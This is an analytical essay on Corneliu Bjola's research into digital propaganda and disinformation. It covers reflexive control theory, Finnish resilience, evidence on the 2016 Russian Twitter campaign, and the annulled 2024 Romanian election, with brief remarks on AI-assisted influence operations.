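# Corneliu Bjola on digital propaganda, disinformation and the "dark side" of digital diplomacy

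## What Bjola means by the "dark side" of digital diplomacy

Corneliu Bjola holds a professorship in digital diplomacy at Oxford University, where he also leads a research group on the subject. He studies how digital technology changes diplomacy and is especially interested in how governments can counter propaganda online. The Oxford Department of International Development's profile, *Corneliu Bjola*, lists training sessions he has held for foreign ministries and diplomatic academies in the United Kingdom, Germany, Israel, Lithuania and elsewhere, and for several United Nations bodies.

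Digital diplomacy is the use of digital platforms by foreign ministries, embassies and international organisations for diplomatic work. Some scholars confine the term to social media, while others extend it to every effect of information technology on diplomats, including email. Much of the work is routine, such as keeping in touch with citizens abroad, promoting trade and putting out information in a crisis. Some of it is open argument. Michael McFaul, a former US ambassador to Russia, used to explain American positions to Russian followers online, and the Russian foreign ministry publicly countered him.

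### The same tools, turned on another country

Bjola set out the "dark side" for working diplomats in *The 'dark side' of digital diplomacy* (2019), a paper for the Elcano Royal Institute, a think tank in Madrid. He starts from a dual-use problem, which is that an embassy that can reach millions of foreigners to encourage trade can also set them against one another. Bjola calls this hostile use a form of "sharp power", a term he takes from a 2017 article by Christopher Walker and Jessica Ludwig. Unlike soft power, which works by attraction, sharp power lets its users "pierce, penetrate or perforate" the politics and information supply of the country they target.

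His main example is Russia. By his figures, the Russian disinformation campaign before the 2016 US presidential election reached more than 150 million Americans, almost eight times the audience of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and Fox. Bjola's companion essay, *The Ethics of Countering Digital Propaganda* (2018), specifies that the news audience is for a single night. The comparison is therefore weaker than it looks, because the campaign's total built up over a longer period. That total also counts people who were shown a post, whether or not it changed their minds. He adds that Russian campaigns in Europe tried to amplify existing tensions around the Brexit referendum, the Catalan separatist vote and the "gilets jaunes" protests in France, and that other governments, including Iran's and China's, have begun to copy the method.

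In the Elcano paper, Bjola formally defines the "dark side" as the strategic use of digital technologies "as tools to counter disinformation and propaganda". Taken literally, this would include an embassy that corrects a false rumour and exclude whoever started it. He cannot mean this, because his first example is the Russian campaign, and he soon describes governments stepping up their efforts to "protect themselves against" the dark side, which makes no sense if the dark side consists of those efforts.

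Bjola uses "dark side" to mean the use of digital platforms to deceive foreign publics and divide them. This sense is clear in the book cited in the footnote to his definition, *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism*, which he edited with James Pamment of Lund University. According to Sepli's (2020) Turkish review of the book, *Dijital Diplomasinin Karanlık Tarafı*, the editors write in their introduction that states and non-state actors can use the tools of digital diplomacy both to draw people into cooperation and to inflame divisions between them. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Matti Saarelainen, director of the European Centre of Excellence for Countering Hybrid Threats, mentions "the use of digital technologies as disinformation and propaganda tools", which is nearly Bjola's sentence without the words "to counter". Those words are most likely a drafting slip, although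 Bjola's reprint at the USC Center on Public Diplomacy repeats them.

Even with that correction, the phrase covers much more than diplomats. Anonymous pro-Kremlin accounts have no diplomatic standing, and neither did the Islamic State, the subject of most of the second half of the 2018 book. The dark side may be easier to understand as a feature of the platforms diplomats use than of diplomacy itself.

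### Propaganda, digital propaganda and disinformation

The term "propaganda" is older and broader than what Bjola worries about. He cites Harold Lasswell, the American communications theorist, who described it as the attempt to influence "collective attitudes by the manipulation of significant symbols". Neither this definition nor other well-known ones require the information to be false. Alexander (2026), in *What is propaganda*, quotes the international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau, for whom propaganda is the use and creation of convictions, moral valuations and emotional preferences "in support of one's own interests". Alexander also quotes a NATO handbook, which defines propaganda as any information spread to influence a group for the sponsor's benefit. By that definition, the German foreign ministry was making propaganda in June 2018 when it launched #EuropeUnited, a campaign of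 verifiable information about what Europeans had achieved together.

Bjola's own term, digital propaganda, is narrower. In the ethics essay he reserves it for information that someone deliberately spreads through digital platforms "to deceive and mislead". A stirring but honest recruiting poster that an army posts on Instagram is propaganda in Lasswell's sense, but not digital propaganda in Bjola's. Disinformation, meaning false or misleading content that someone knowingly spreads, is very close to Bjola's term, and he often switches between the two words within a paragraph. If the two differ, disinformation is the content and digital propaganda is the act of spreading it.

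The narrower definition is useful because Bjola wants to know what a government may do to those who direct digital propaganda at it. Under NATO's definition, a government could claim the same right to act against any foreign critic who has something to gain. But the narrower definition depends on the sender's purpose, which is harder to check than accuracy. The European Commission, whose count of pro-Kremlin disinformation Bjola cites, looked for stories that contradicted publicly available facts, which a fact-checker can do using public sources. Purpose is hard to establish without knowing who the sender is, and Bjola concedes in the same essay that the holder of a social media account can mask their identity fairly easily.

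*A digital ménage à trois* (Briant and Wanless, 2019), a chapter in the Bjola and Pamment book, examines how political actors tried to manage and exploit leaks of genuine documents in the 2016 US election and in the Panama Papers, a huge disclosure of records from an offshore law firm. Before the election, WikiLeaks published the emails of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's campaign. According to Sepli's summary of the chapter, WikiLeaks spread them to discredit Clinton, and the source stayed hidden.

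Even if every email was authentic, the leak could still count as digital propaganda in two ways. The leaker might select and time the material so that readers mistake a routine message for a scandal, which deceives them about what the documents mean. Or the leaker might conceal that a foreign state is behind the release, which deceives them about its source. Bjola lists the deliberate masking of sources among the ways disinformation against Western societies works.

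If concealing the source were enough to make a leak digital propaganda, though, the Panama Papers would count too, since they also came from an anonymous source. Briant and Wanless call the role of covert sources in investigative journalism "legitimate, necessary and long-established". Calling the Podesta leak digital propaganda therefore requires showing that the leaker meant readers to believe something untrue. A leaker who only wanted Clinton to lose, and relied on real emails to achieve that, falls outside Bjola's definition regardless of the damage. The editors, Bjola and Pamment, seem less strict in practice. In their *Introduction*, they present strategic leaks as a technique of influence and call for more research on how leaking relates to "changing methods of propaganda", which fits Lasswell's definition better than Bjola's.

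The definition is easier to apply to a truthful but one-sided wartime meme. In August 2014, after Moscow had said that its soldiers crossed into Ukraine by mistake, Canada's delegation to NATO tweeted a mock geography guide for Russian troops who "keep getting lost". Lasswell would have called this propaganda, since it uses a symbol and a joke to influence attitudes. But the joke doesn't deceive, because it depends on the audience knowing the facts, and Bjola presents it to embassies as a success. He has since written about Ukraine's "meme machine" as digital diplomacy.

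It is harder to show that a long run of such posts is not propaganda. According to *Strategic Digital Information Operations (SDIOs)*, platforms and users have become better at catching lies, and states and other actors have responded by moving to half-truths, versions of events built from only part of the truth. A ministry at war can publicise every enemy atrocity and none by its own side without lying in any single post. Whether the series is digital propaganda depends on whether the ministry wants its audience to conclude that its own side has committed none. That seems the right question, but outsiders can rarely answer it because few ministries write such a purpose down.

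### The 2018 book

Routledge published *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* on 11 December 2018 with a copyright date of 2019, so citations disagree about the year. It has an introduction and conclusion by the editors and nine chapters in two parts, the first on strategic communication and the second on countering violent extremism. According to the Oxford Department of International Development's notice, *New book co-edited by Corneliu Bjola explores use of digital technology*, the chapters share the thesis that governments must fit their responses to the political context that allows digital propaganda to reach and influence vulnerable audiences. This thesis counts against applying any standard remedy, such as deleting accounts or publishing corrections, in the same way everywhere.

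Bjola opens the first part with a chapter on reflexive control, the Soviet idea of feeding an opponent information so that the opponent freely makes the decision one wants. Howard Nothhaft, Pamment and two colleagues then ask how a Western society forms its opinions. They describe a chain from evidence to experts, elites, the media and finally the public. According to Sepli, they argue that such a society should trust its citizens' judgement and does not need to protect them through censorship. Briant and Wanless follow with a chapter on leaks. Eva-Karin Olsson, Charlotte Wagnsson and Kajsa Hammargård then study the European Union and NATO. They found that NATO was busy maintaining its legitimacy among its own members, while the EU had entered the information war, more actively after Russia seized Crimea and the Islamic State rose. This is mildly surprising, since one would expect the military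 alliance to fight the information war and the economic peace project to look after its legitimacy.

The second part is more concrete. Alicia Kearns argues that governments are no longer the only ones to wage hybrid warfare, which blends military and non-military means. Hezbollah is the usual example. Ilan Manor and Rhys Crilley studied tweets from December 2016 and January 2017 by the account of the international coalition against the Islamic State, 56% of which included images. The tweets kept to four themes: a better future after liberation, the group's lies, its military losses, and a struggle over Islam itself. Manor and Crilley conclude that those who counter extremists need to think as hard about pictures as extremists do. Sean Aday compares the violent videos of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State. Al-Qaeda filmed in a plain documentary style, whereas the Islamic State used lighting, several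 cameras, music and scenes that imitate the video game *Call of Duty*. Aday attributes the wider reach of the Islamic State's videos to these borrowings from popular culture.

### Dissent inside the book, and its reception

Two chapters question the enterprise. Cristina Archetti, a professor of media and communication at the University of Oslo, wrote the one on "the unbearable thinness of strategic communication". According to Sepli, Archetti argues that defence and security officials prize strategic communication but have not clearly defined it, and so have no doctrine for it. Archetti also argues that they treat extremism as a matter of ideology, to be answered with a better message, and ignore the material side of extremist movements. The University of Oslo's announcement of an earlier talk, *Extremism, Communication and the Media*, already describes Archetti as criticising outdated models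 of communication, an excessive focus on messaging and the "demonization of the internet and social media".

Archetti also cites research on the 2016 election that found fake news neither changed the result nor caused polarisation. These findings are in tension with Bjola's figure of 150 million exposed Americans and his claim that the long-term impact of digital propaganda on a state can arguably match that of a conventional attack. They do not rule out his concern entirely, because a campaign that changed no votes might still erode confidence in institutions, which is the aim of information warfare according to the Oxford notice.

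Akil Awan, Alister Miskimmon and Ben O'Loughlin close the second part by attacking what they call a double fetish, of the digital and of countering violent extremism. Their research unit quotes the argument at length in NewPolCom's *New publication countering online propaganda and extremism*. Once officials see the task as a digital one, they argue, officials measure success by whether "our" content outnumbers "theirs". Twitter's mass removal of accounts that supported the Islamic State in 2015 then looks like progress, and nobody has to ask why the group's story appealed to anyone. To explain that appeal, they point to political disenfranchisement, economic marginalisation, crises of identity and xenophobia. A counter-message, they write, "cannot refute lived experience". They see only a small role for the online fight, and they warn that the next extremist group will take up the same grievances.

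This takes the editors' thesis further than they do. If propaganda depends on political context to work, a foreign ministry's digital team controls very little of what matters. But the argument is strongest for the case it was meant to explain, recruitment to the Islamic State, because joining is an enormous step that a video alone is unlikely to persuade anyone to take. People who spread foreign disinformation usually want far less from their audience, such as sharing a post, doubting a news report or perhaps staying at home on election day. Content may matter more when the person who sees it has so little at stake.

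On the publisher's page, Philip Seib of the University of Southern California calls the book "essential reading", and Shawn Powers of the US Agency for Global Media praises its "succinct conceptual framework". Sepli's review is more useful than these endorsements. Sepli considers the book a success and its chapters a coherent whole, but finds the first part rather abstract and the second easier to follow because it uses cases. To Sepli, the book's measures against extremists look more like propaganda than diplomacy. Sepli also objects that nobody explains what digital diplomacy is or how it works, and that diplomats appear only in a sentence or two of the conclusion. Sepli suggests that newcomers first read *Digital Diplomacy: Theory and Practice*, the 2015 volume that Bjola edited with Marcus Holmes. The complaint about missing diplomats is fair, but Bjola had already partly addressed it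 in an Elcano paper that offered five tactics for embassies and came out on 15 January 2019, five weeks after the book.

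## How digital propaganda works, in Bjola's account

Bjola's explanation of digital propaganda began with Russia's conflict with Ukraine. In early 2015 the European Union's diplomatic service created the East StratCom Team to catalogue Russian disinformation, strengthen the media against it and promote the EU's soft power. In *Digital containment*, Pamment and Bjola (2016) classified examples of this disinformation to work out why it succeeded and how the EU and NATO might limit it. They attributed its success to strategic asymmetry, tactical flexibility and plausible deniability.

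### Three features and a remedy

Pamment and Bjola use "strategic asymmetry" to mean the differences among the EU's own media systems, not the contrast between Russia's controlled media and the West's open ones. These differences allow a story that fails in one member state to succeed in another. Bjola and Papadakis, in *Digital Propaganda, Counterpublics and the Disruption of the Public Sphere* (2020), describe Finnish political reporting as free of the heavy partisanship common elsewhere, so a site with the slant and style of a British tabloid looks illegitimate there. In Slovakia, by contrast, the intelligence service named self-styled "alternative" media as the most important channel for propaganda against the EU and NATO, as the analyst Jakub Kalenský told the U.S. House of Representatives (2019).

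Tactical flexibility means identifying disenfranchised or vulnerable audiences and tailoring a story to each. In Germany's "Lisa case", a false story with Russian backing claimed that Arab migrants had assaulted a German-Russian girl. It exploited existing hostility to migrants and Muslims.

Propagandists gain plausible deniability by masking the source. Kalenský described outlets that hide their links to the Kremlin and present themselves as independent while repeating what Russian state media broadcast. Readers who would discount a state broadcaster have no reason to discount these outlets, and Moscow can disown them.

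Pamment and Bjola's remedy, digital containment, also has three parts: governments should support media literacy and source criticism (the habit of asking who is behind a story), make their institutions more resilient, and offer one clear and coherent strategic narrative. The narrative is needed partly because allies who answer the same false story in contradictory ways make it more believable.

The term "digital containment" comes from the Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan recommended "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment of Russian expansive tendencies" (quoted by the defence blog Strategic Study India, 2016). Containing disinformation takes similar patience, because a government tries to keep the effects small for as long as the campaign lasts and does not expect to stop every lie. Kennan also thought that much depended on the health of Western societies,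 and targeted countries likewise carry out all three parts of digital containment at home.

In other respects the analogy fails. An alliance could defend the border that Soviet power had to cross, but defending a border doesn't stop a false story once a citizen who likes it has passed it on. Kennan's advice also assumed an expansionist opponent, whereas research from the Carnegie Endowment (2023) suggests that Russian information warfare may be mainly about protecting the regime. If so, Moscow could see a louder and more coherent Western narrative as the attack it fears, and respond with more disinformation.

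Bjola has not used the term "containment" consistently either. In 2016, he treated media literacy as the first part of containment. In the Finnish study, he and Papadakis list containment among the ways to keep disinformation out of a country's information space, and they list media literacy separately, as a way to stop people from believing what gets in.

### Reflexive control

Bjola wrote a second, shorter piece for the same journal, "Propaganda in the digital age", but he sets out the theory of reflexive control in his chapter of the 2018 Bjola and Pamment book. There he asks whether one state can lead another to act against its own interests.

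Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet military researcher who later emigrated to the United States, began developing the theory of reflexive control in the early 1960s. Timothy Thomas, a former director of Soviet studies at the US Army Russian Institute, found that Russian military and intelligence circles kept working on it after the Soviet Union collapsed. The controller leads the opponent to the desired decision using only information prepared for that purpose, without force or payment.

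The controller first studies the opponent's "filter", the knowledge, experience and habits through which the opponent makes sense of a situation. Understanding the whole filter requires more information than anyone can easily collect, so the controller usually looks for a weak link in it, such as a prejudice or vanity, and designs a message to exploit it.

The message can change what the opponent knows or how the opponent judges that information, and it can bring about a decision or prevent one. Bjola illustrates the four combinations with the example of someone who wants to send a tourist to city X rather than city Y.

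| | Bring about a decision ("constructive") | Prevent a decision ("destructive") |
|---|---|---|
| Change the information | The tourist hears attractive things about X | The tourist hears bad things about Y |
| Change the judgement | The tourist comes to value the kind of attraction X has | The tourist comes to value attractions Y lacks |

The top row describes ordinary propaganda. Bjola's historical example is the Byzantine court, whose ceremonies impressed the empire's superiority on foreign visitors. The bottom row describes the more ambitious part of the theory, and Bjola leaves open whether it works in practice.

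The opponent may be doing the same thing. Colonel S. Leonenko, a Russian theorist, therefore counts degrees of "reflex". A side's degree is zero if it ignores how its opponent behaves, one if it predicts the opponent's behaviour but assumes that the opponent is not predicting its own, two if it also allows for the opponent's predictions, and so on. The side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning, although each step makes the contest harder to control. According to Lefebvre and his colleagues, the method works best on a target who does not notice it. A target who does notice can infer the sender's intentions from the message. The sender may then still be able to block the target's decisions through pressure, deception or artificial deadlines, but can no longer steer them.

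Bjola thinks digital platforms make the theory more credible, because a controller can use social media data to profile how people reason and then send each group its own message. But he says the theory fits individuals better than societies, since it is unclear how to map the filter of a large group. Data about what people click on may help, but it does not amount to a model of how they decide. Doroshenko and Lukito (2021), in *Trollfare*, nonetheless found the theory a useful framework for studying the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran large numbers of fake accounts. They examined how the agency combined news sites and social media against Ukraine during the fighting in Donbas, and described it as blurring the line between fact and fiction.

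An angry denial is one reaction an attacker might want. Suppose a hostile government wants Finland's Russian speakers to distrust the Finnish state. It knows that one minister is proud of the country's child welfare system and reacts badly to insults, and it treats this as the weak link. Anonymous accounts post a video of a weeping mother who says social workers took her son because she is Russian. The minister goes on television, calls the story a Kremlin lie and calls those who shared it traitors. The broadcast spreads the video from a few thousand viewers to the whole country. Russian-speaking parents who shared it out of worry have now heard a minister question their loyalty. Confidentiality rules stop the ministry from releasing the file, so the denial comes without proof.

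The minister told the truth but still did what the attacker wanted. The attacker did not need most viewers to believe the video. This is why Bjola gives embassies a list of ten questions that starts with which reaction would "reflexively" serve the opponent's aims. This is harder to answer than whether the story is false, because it depends on what the opponent wants.

Bjola concludes that the more actively a state responds to disinformation, the weaker the reflexive effect, citing the United Kingdom and the Baltic states. But the minister in the example was very active, so the kind of response probably matters more than the amount.

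Reflexive control theory is also hard to refute. Bjola opens his chapter with the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018, and lists what Moscow might have gained from a confrontation. It could have raised turnout in Russia's presidential election two weeks later, separated Britain from its allies, or provoked Britain into punishing rich Russians in London, who would then have needed the Kremlin more. British anger fits the first and third explanations, and British restraint could be read as successful intimidation. Bjola admits that such claims remain "informed speculation" without a credible framework. Reflexive control alone does not solve this problem, because an analyst also needs evidence of what the sender wanted before the target reacted.

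### Finland and its counterpublics

Reflexive control mainly concerns decision-makers. The Finnish study, which Bjola wrote with Krysianna Papadakis of Oxford, examines how propaganda gets from ordinary users to them. It divides the public sphere, where citizens debate public affairs, into a "microsphere" of everyday experience and a "macrosphere" of political decisions. Someone plants a false story in the microsphere, the story gains followers, and the followers press the government until it changes a policy.

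Bjola and Papadakis call the link between the two levels an "unruly counterpublic". The philosopher Nancy Fraser used "counterpublic" for the separate forums in which subordinated groups, such as women or ethnic minorities, work out how they see their own interests. Bjola and Papadakis extend the word to radical groups that may reject democratic principles. Disinformation gives such a group emotionally charged subjects to gather around, and shared emotion turns into shared identity. Some of these groups then try to reach the wider public. The more extreme their claims, the less likely the political system is to accept them, and the rejection radicalises the groups further. Bjola and Papadakis fear that people in the public sphere will no longer be able to agree on how to tell whether a claim is true.

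They tested this account on four Finnish cases, using academic and media reports and seven interviews from April 2018:

- From about 2009, Russian media claimed that Finnish social services were taking children from Russian parents. Russia's children's ombudsman accused Finland of "juvenile terror". Johan Bäckman, an informal leader of Finland's pro-Kremlin counterpublic, spread the story inside the country.
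- In 2015 and 2016, more than 2,000 asylum seekers crossed a normally quiet border from Russia. Large numbers arrived a week after Finland had backed renewed EU sanctions.
- Online abusers went after journalists and researchers who wrote about Russian disinformation. Jessikka Aro, a reporter at the public broadcaster Yle, received messages from someone who posed as her dead father. In October 2018 a Helsinki court sentenced Ilja Janitskin, the founder of the site MV-Lehti, to 22 months in prison and gave Bäckman a one-year suspended sentence.
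- MV-Lehti and the forum Hommaforum attracted readers who distrusted the established media and opposed immigration, Islam and feminism.

The child custody story posed the minister's problem in real life, and the Finnish authorities handled it better. The Ministry for Social Affairs and Health coordinated its reply with the foreign ministry and the relevant embassies, and officials worked openly with journalists to correct false claims almost as soon as they appeared. The story never became a defining cause for the counterpublic. Bjola and Papadakis credit this coordination, which they think rested on more general strengths: schools that teach media literacy, a trusted and largely non-partisan press, little corruption, and cooperation between government and civil society. The prime minister's office also began training more than 100 officials to detect and counter disinformation.

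Bjola and Papadakis are less confident about the microsphere. Most followers of the website MV-Lehti were not Russian agents, and amateurs ran most sites of this kind. Finland's anti-immigration movement was growing online by 2003, long before the Russian campaigns of 2014. They conclude that digital propaganda needs existing divisions to succeed. They therefore find the comparison with a virus imperfect, since part of the population may welcome the message.

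The evidence supports some parts of this account better than others. None of the four cases includes the last step, in which a story from the microsphere changes government policy. The border case began with real people at the border and put pressure on the government directly. It also does not fit the study's definition of digital propaganda, which requires "verifiably false or misleading information". Vesa Häkkinen, a foreign ministry official, told the researchers that it was "not disinformation exactly" but "a message of some kind". Four of the seven interviewees worked for the Finnish state, three of them at the foreign ministry, so much of the praise for the official response comes from people who took part in it. Because the study covers only one country, it cannot show which of Finland's many advantages were decisive.

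Later events do not settle that question. Anneli Ahonen, writing for the NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, notes that Russia had repeatedly tried to intimidate Finland out of joining NATO. Support for membership had long stood at around 20 to 30%, but it rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Finland applied in May 2022. The campaign against membership failed, but the invasion explains this better than media education does.

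Recent assessments of Finland are still fairly positive, with the same reservation about divisions. Saari, Moilanen and Hautala (2025) call the country's resilience "decent" and credit education, media literacy and trust in institutions, but worry about polarisation and a possible decline in education. Rasi-Heikkinen (2025), in *Empowering through literacy*, finds that Finnish media education has trouble reaching adults and older people. This gap matters because school lessons don't reach voters who left school decades ago.

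### Did the 2016 campaign change anyone's mind?

Bjola returned to the 2016 US presidential election in *Digital propaganda as Symbolic Convergence* (2022), a handbook chapter about Russian advertisements during the campaign. His figure of 150 million exposed Americans probably rests largely on Facebook's estimate that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian state-sponsored content over two years.

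The best evidence on persuasion comes from Twitter. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 American users through the 2016 campaign. The polling company YouGov asked them about their views in April and October, and after the election asked how they had voted. The researchers collected the 1.2 billion posts that accounts followed by these users made over eight months, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

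Reach was wide but extremely uneven. About 63% of the sample could have seen at least one Russian post, which implies that some 32 million Americans could have. But 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of all exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

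Eady and colleagues then compared each person's answers before and after and found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in respondents' ideology, positions on eight policy issues, or views of how far apart the candidates stood. For 17 of 18 outcomes, they could rule out a relationship larger than a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. They estimate from their model that the Russian posts changed Trump's support by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

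They compare this range with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his narrowest, but he won Michigan by about 0.22 points. Even this smaller margin probably does not support the idea that Twitter posts decided the election. The estimate applies to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults, so even the top of the range comes to roughly 0.16 points across the adult population. To win the election, Hillary Clinton would also have needed Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, where Trump's margins were larger.

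The study was observational, so people who followed certain accounts may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. It covers only one platform, includes posts that users might have scrolled past, and leaves out the hacked emails. It also has little power to detect the effects of heavy exposure, because 1% of the sample is about 15 people.

Even so, Bjola cannot use the 150 million figure as a measure of damage. The results also don't support his broader claim that digital propaganda can have as great a long-term effect as a conventional attack. The results on perceived polarisation count against the idea that the campaign widened divisions among ordinary users, at least over seven months.

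Reflexive control does better, because it does not require anyone to believe the posts. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Speculation that Russia had decided the election fed doubts about Trump's legitimacy and distrust of the electoral system, which may have made Americans readier to accept claims of fraud in 2020. If this is right, American politicians and journalists did much of the damage by reacting as they did, much like the Finnish minister. Nobody has measured how much of the distrust came from this speculation, though, and the effect would look the same whether Moscow had planned it or benefited by accident. The possibility is awkward for Bjola, because repeating the figure of 150 million without explaining what exposure means makes the campaign look more powerful than it was.

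The claim about counterpublics also holds in a weaker form. The Russian posts went mostly to committed partisans, which fits the view that propaganda feeds existing divisions. Santos Okholm (2025), in *Conditions of subversive reach*, likewise notes that scholars now doubt whether Russia can persuade the general public in the West, and that Russian propaganda outlets have long concentrated on fringe communities. But reaching these communities does not show that Russia made them larger or angrier, and the Finnish cases do not separate Russia's contribution from what the counterpublics would have done anyway. To find out, researchers would have to follow readers of sites like MV-Lehti specifically, over several years, because a national sample contains too few of them.

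## How automation and AI amplify influence operations

In 2016 the Internet Research Agency needed people to write its posts and run its accounts. Bjola's recent work is about technology that might spread such material further with less labour. He tends to call this technology "algorithmic", a word that covers three different things.

Coordinated accounts are profiles that one operator controls, by hand or with software, to make a few people look like a crowd. The platforms' recommendation algorithms determine which posts each user sees, and favour those that already attract views, likes and comments. Generative AI produces text, images and voices, and can imitate a real person.

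An operation can combine AI, automation and algorithmic amplification. For example, AI writes a thousand comments, a thousand automated accounts post them under a video, and the platform's algorithm counts the activity as popularity and shows the video to more people. Each technology can also work alone. A troll farm can operate without AI, and an algorithm will promote an extremist whose popularity is real.

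### Generative AI and the diplomats

Bjola has written about generative AI mainly as something diplomats will use. He and Ilan Manor set out three scenarios in the journal *Place Branding and Public Diplomacy*. The scenarios differ in how many areas of diplomatic work the technology reaches ("horizontal acceleration") and how deeply it changes each one ("vertical acceleration"). In the Dedalus scenario, AI helps with a few daily routines. In the Heracles scenario, AI systems deal with one another and human diplomats only carry messages, which Bjola and Manor call "the end of diplomacy". They expect many foreign ministries to end up in the Pygmalion scenario, which lies between the other two.

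The scenarios bear only indirectly on disinformation. One can infer that a Heracles ministry would be more exposed to it, since its systems might act on false reports that no human had read. In the same special issue, Rolf Fredheim and Bjola's co-editor Pamment address disinformation directly. According to Olga Rauhut Kompaniets's summary of the issue, they see the threat as coming from people working with AI, for example in troll farms, and not from autonomous systems. In *Assessing the risks and opportunities posed by AI-enhanced influence operations*, Fredheim and Pamment (2025) also point out that operators can run open models on their own machines, without the safeguards that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build into theirs.

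### Romania's annulled election

Bjola's main case is the Romanian presidential election of 2024, which he analysed in NATO Review, the alliance's online magazine, in February 2025. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist with little public profile, won the first round on 24 November with just under 23% of the vote. The runner-up had just over 19%. Georgescu had called members of the Iron Guard, Romania's interwar fascist movement, "heroes" and described Ukraine as an "invented state". He had also promised to reconsider the role of an American missile defence base at Deveselu. The Constitutional Court annulled the result on 6 December.

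Bjola relies on two main pieces of evidence. Declassified intelligence reports described 25,000 TikTok accounts, some dormant since 2016, that began supporting Georgescu in the weeks before the vote. The Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank, examined more than 3,500 messages promoting him and traced most of them to Russia or affiliated actors, including the state broadcasters RT and Sputnik.

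This evidence concerns coordinated accounts and, less directly, TikTok's algorithm. Bjola gives no example of an AI-written post or a deepfake from the campaign, and mentions deepfakes only in describing NATO's policy. The intelligence reports show scale on TikTok, while the think tank's evidence of Russian origin comes from a group of platforms in which Bjola names Telegram, Facebook, X and YouTube, so the two support each other less than they seem to. He adds that a Telegram channel linked to Iranian state media posted about Georgescu 15 times between 25 November and 4 December. Those posts began the day after the vote, so they cannot have helped him win it.

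Bjola explains the campaign as an instance of "persistent operational friction", by which he means influence that an operator builds up slowly and uses when it is needed. The operator first seeds narratives, in this case that the EU, NATO and Western elites exploit Romania, and builds networks of accounts, channels and websites that keep repeating them. At a critical moment the operator activates the networks, and the message spreads fast because the audience has heard it before. For example, a regional Telegram group might complain about foreign landowners for three years and then recommend a candidate in the last two weeks of a campaign. Bjola connects this method to a Russian doctrine of maintaining a "positive informational background".

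The accounts dormant since 2016 are probably not evidence of such patience. TikTok did not open outside China until 2017, so these profiles probably began on Musical.ly, a lip-synching app whose users TikTok absorbed in 2018. A Russian officer is unlikely to have registered them for a Romanian election eight years away. Someone more likely bought them, which takes weeks. Bjola also gives no dated example of the earlier seeding. To confirm the sequence, a researcher would have to find the same channels pushing the anti-Western story years before and then switching to Georgescu.

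### What investigators had found by late 2026

The most detailed findings so far are about money. In October 2026 Romanian prosecutors indicted Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman known on TikTok as "bogpr", for bribing voters. *Bogdan Peschir, financier of Calin Georgescu's TikTok campaign, indicted for bribing voters* (Pușcaș, 2026) lists 874 alleged acts between 13 October and 27 November 2024, worth a total of $290,225. Six were cryptocurrency transfers and 868 were TikTok "gifts", virtual items that viewers buy for other users, who can turn them into money. The gifts went to 105 users. Some were influencers, whom Peșchir allegedly paid to promote Georgescu under the pretence of rewarding creative work. Others were voters who declared their support during live streams, and users came to believe that a vote for Georgescu would earn them a gift. Digi24's *Nu fac nimic la întâmplare* (2026) puts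 Peșchir's total support for the online campaign at about $1 million. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

According to Mediafax's *Le-am dat șah-mat la TikTok. Punem președinte nou* (2026), which draws on transcripts from the case file, Peșchir also offered the campaign money and methods for pushing its live streams to the top of TikTok's rankings. If the prosecutors are right, this was algorithmic amplification, as Bjola suspected, but Peșchir, a Romanian businessman, bought part of it by paying real people.

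The funding of the rest is disputed. In December 2024 the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had found that the National Liberals, a governing party with its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, paid for one hashtag campaign that helped Georgescu. Buciu (2026), in *Stenograme*, likewise reports that a campaign for Ciucă was diverted and adapted to support Georgescu, who had declared no campaign spending. Bjola had mentioned "cloned or hijacked campaigns" as another reason for suspicion, but they are also a reason for caution, because some of what looked like a foreign operation may have been a Romanian party's advertising that ended up helping a rival. Russia could still have boosted material that Romanians had paid for, which would make its role easy to deny.

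Two other prosecutions of Georgescu reveal little about how he won. Mediafax's *The trial of Călin Georgescu and Horațiu Potra begins* (2026) concerns an alleged plan, made after the annulment, for people with military training to turn protests in Bucharest violent. Georgescu, the mercenary leader Potra and 20 others were due to go on trial on 9 September 2026. A fraud indictment followed in November, but according to Teraz.sk's *V Rumunsku obžalovali exkandidáta na prezidenta Georgescua z podvodu* (2026), the group in question stopped operating in October 2023, a year before the campaign.

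The role of TikTok's algorithm remains unmeasured. On 17 December 2024 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether the company had failed to "assess and mitigate systemic risks" to the election, as AFP reported in Fortune (2024). The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to do this. John Albert (2024), in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*, contrasted the slow analysis the law envisages with the political scramble a crisis produces. A Commission spokesperson called TikTok "extremely cooperative" in February 2026, according to Reuters' *TikTok extremely cooperative with EU's probe on Romania election, Commission spokesperson says* (2026). Yet Costache (2026), in *Comisia Europeană continuă ancheta împotriva TikTok după alegerile prezidențiale din noiembrie 2024*, found the inquiry still open in October, with a possible fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

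### Was the annulment a Russian success?

Bjola argues that the annulment was "in itself, a strategic success for Russia". In his view, the primary aim was to weaken confidence in Romanian democracy and show other NATO members that their elections were equally vulnerable, and Georgescu's victory was secondary.

The court's unanimous decision rested on other grounds. It found that someone had manipulated voters and denied the candidates equal opportunity through the opaque and unlawful use of digital technologies and AI, and that the campaign had used undeclared money. The judges mentioned AI but focused mostly on the exploitation of platform algorithms and unlabelled election material. None of these grounds depends on Russian involvement, and what has emerged about Peșchir's spending since 2024 has strengthened the point about undeclared money.

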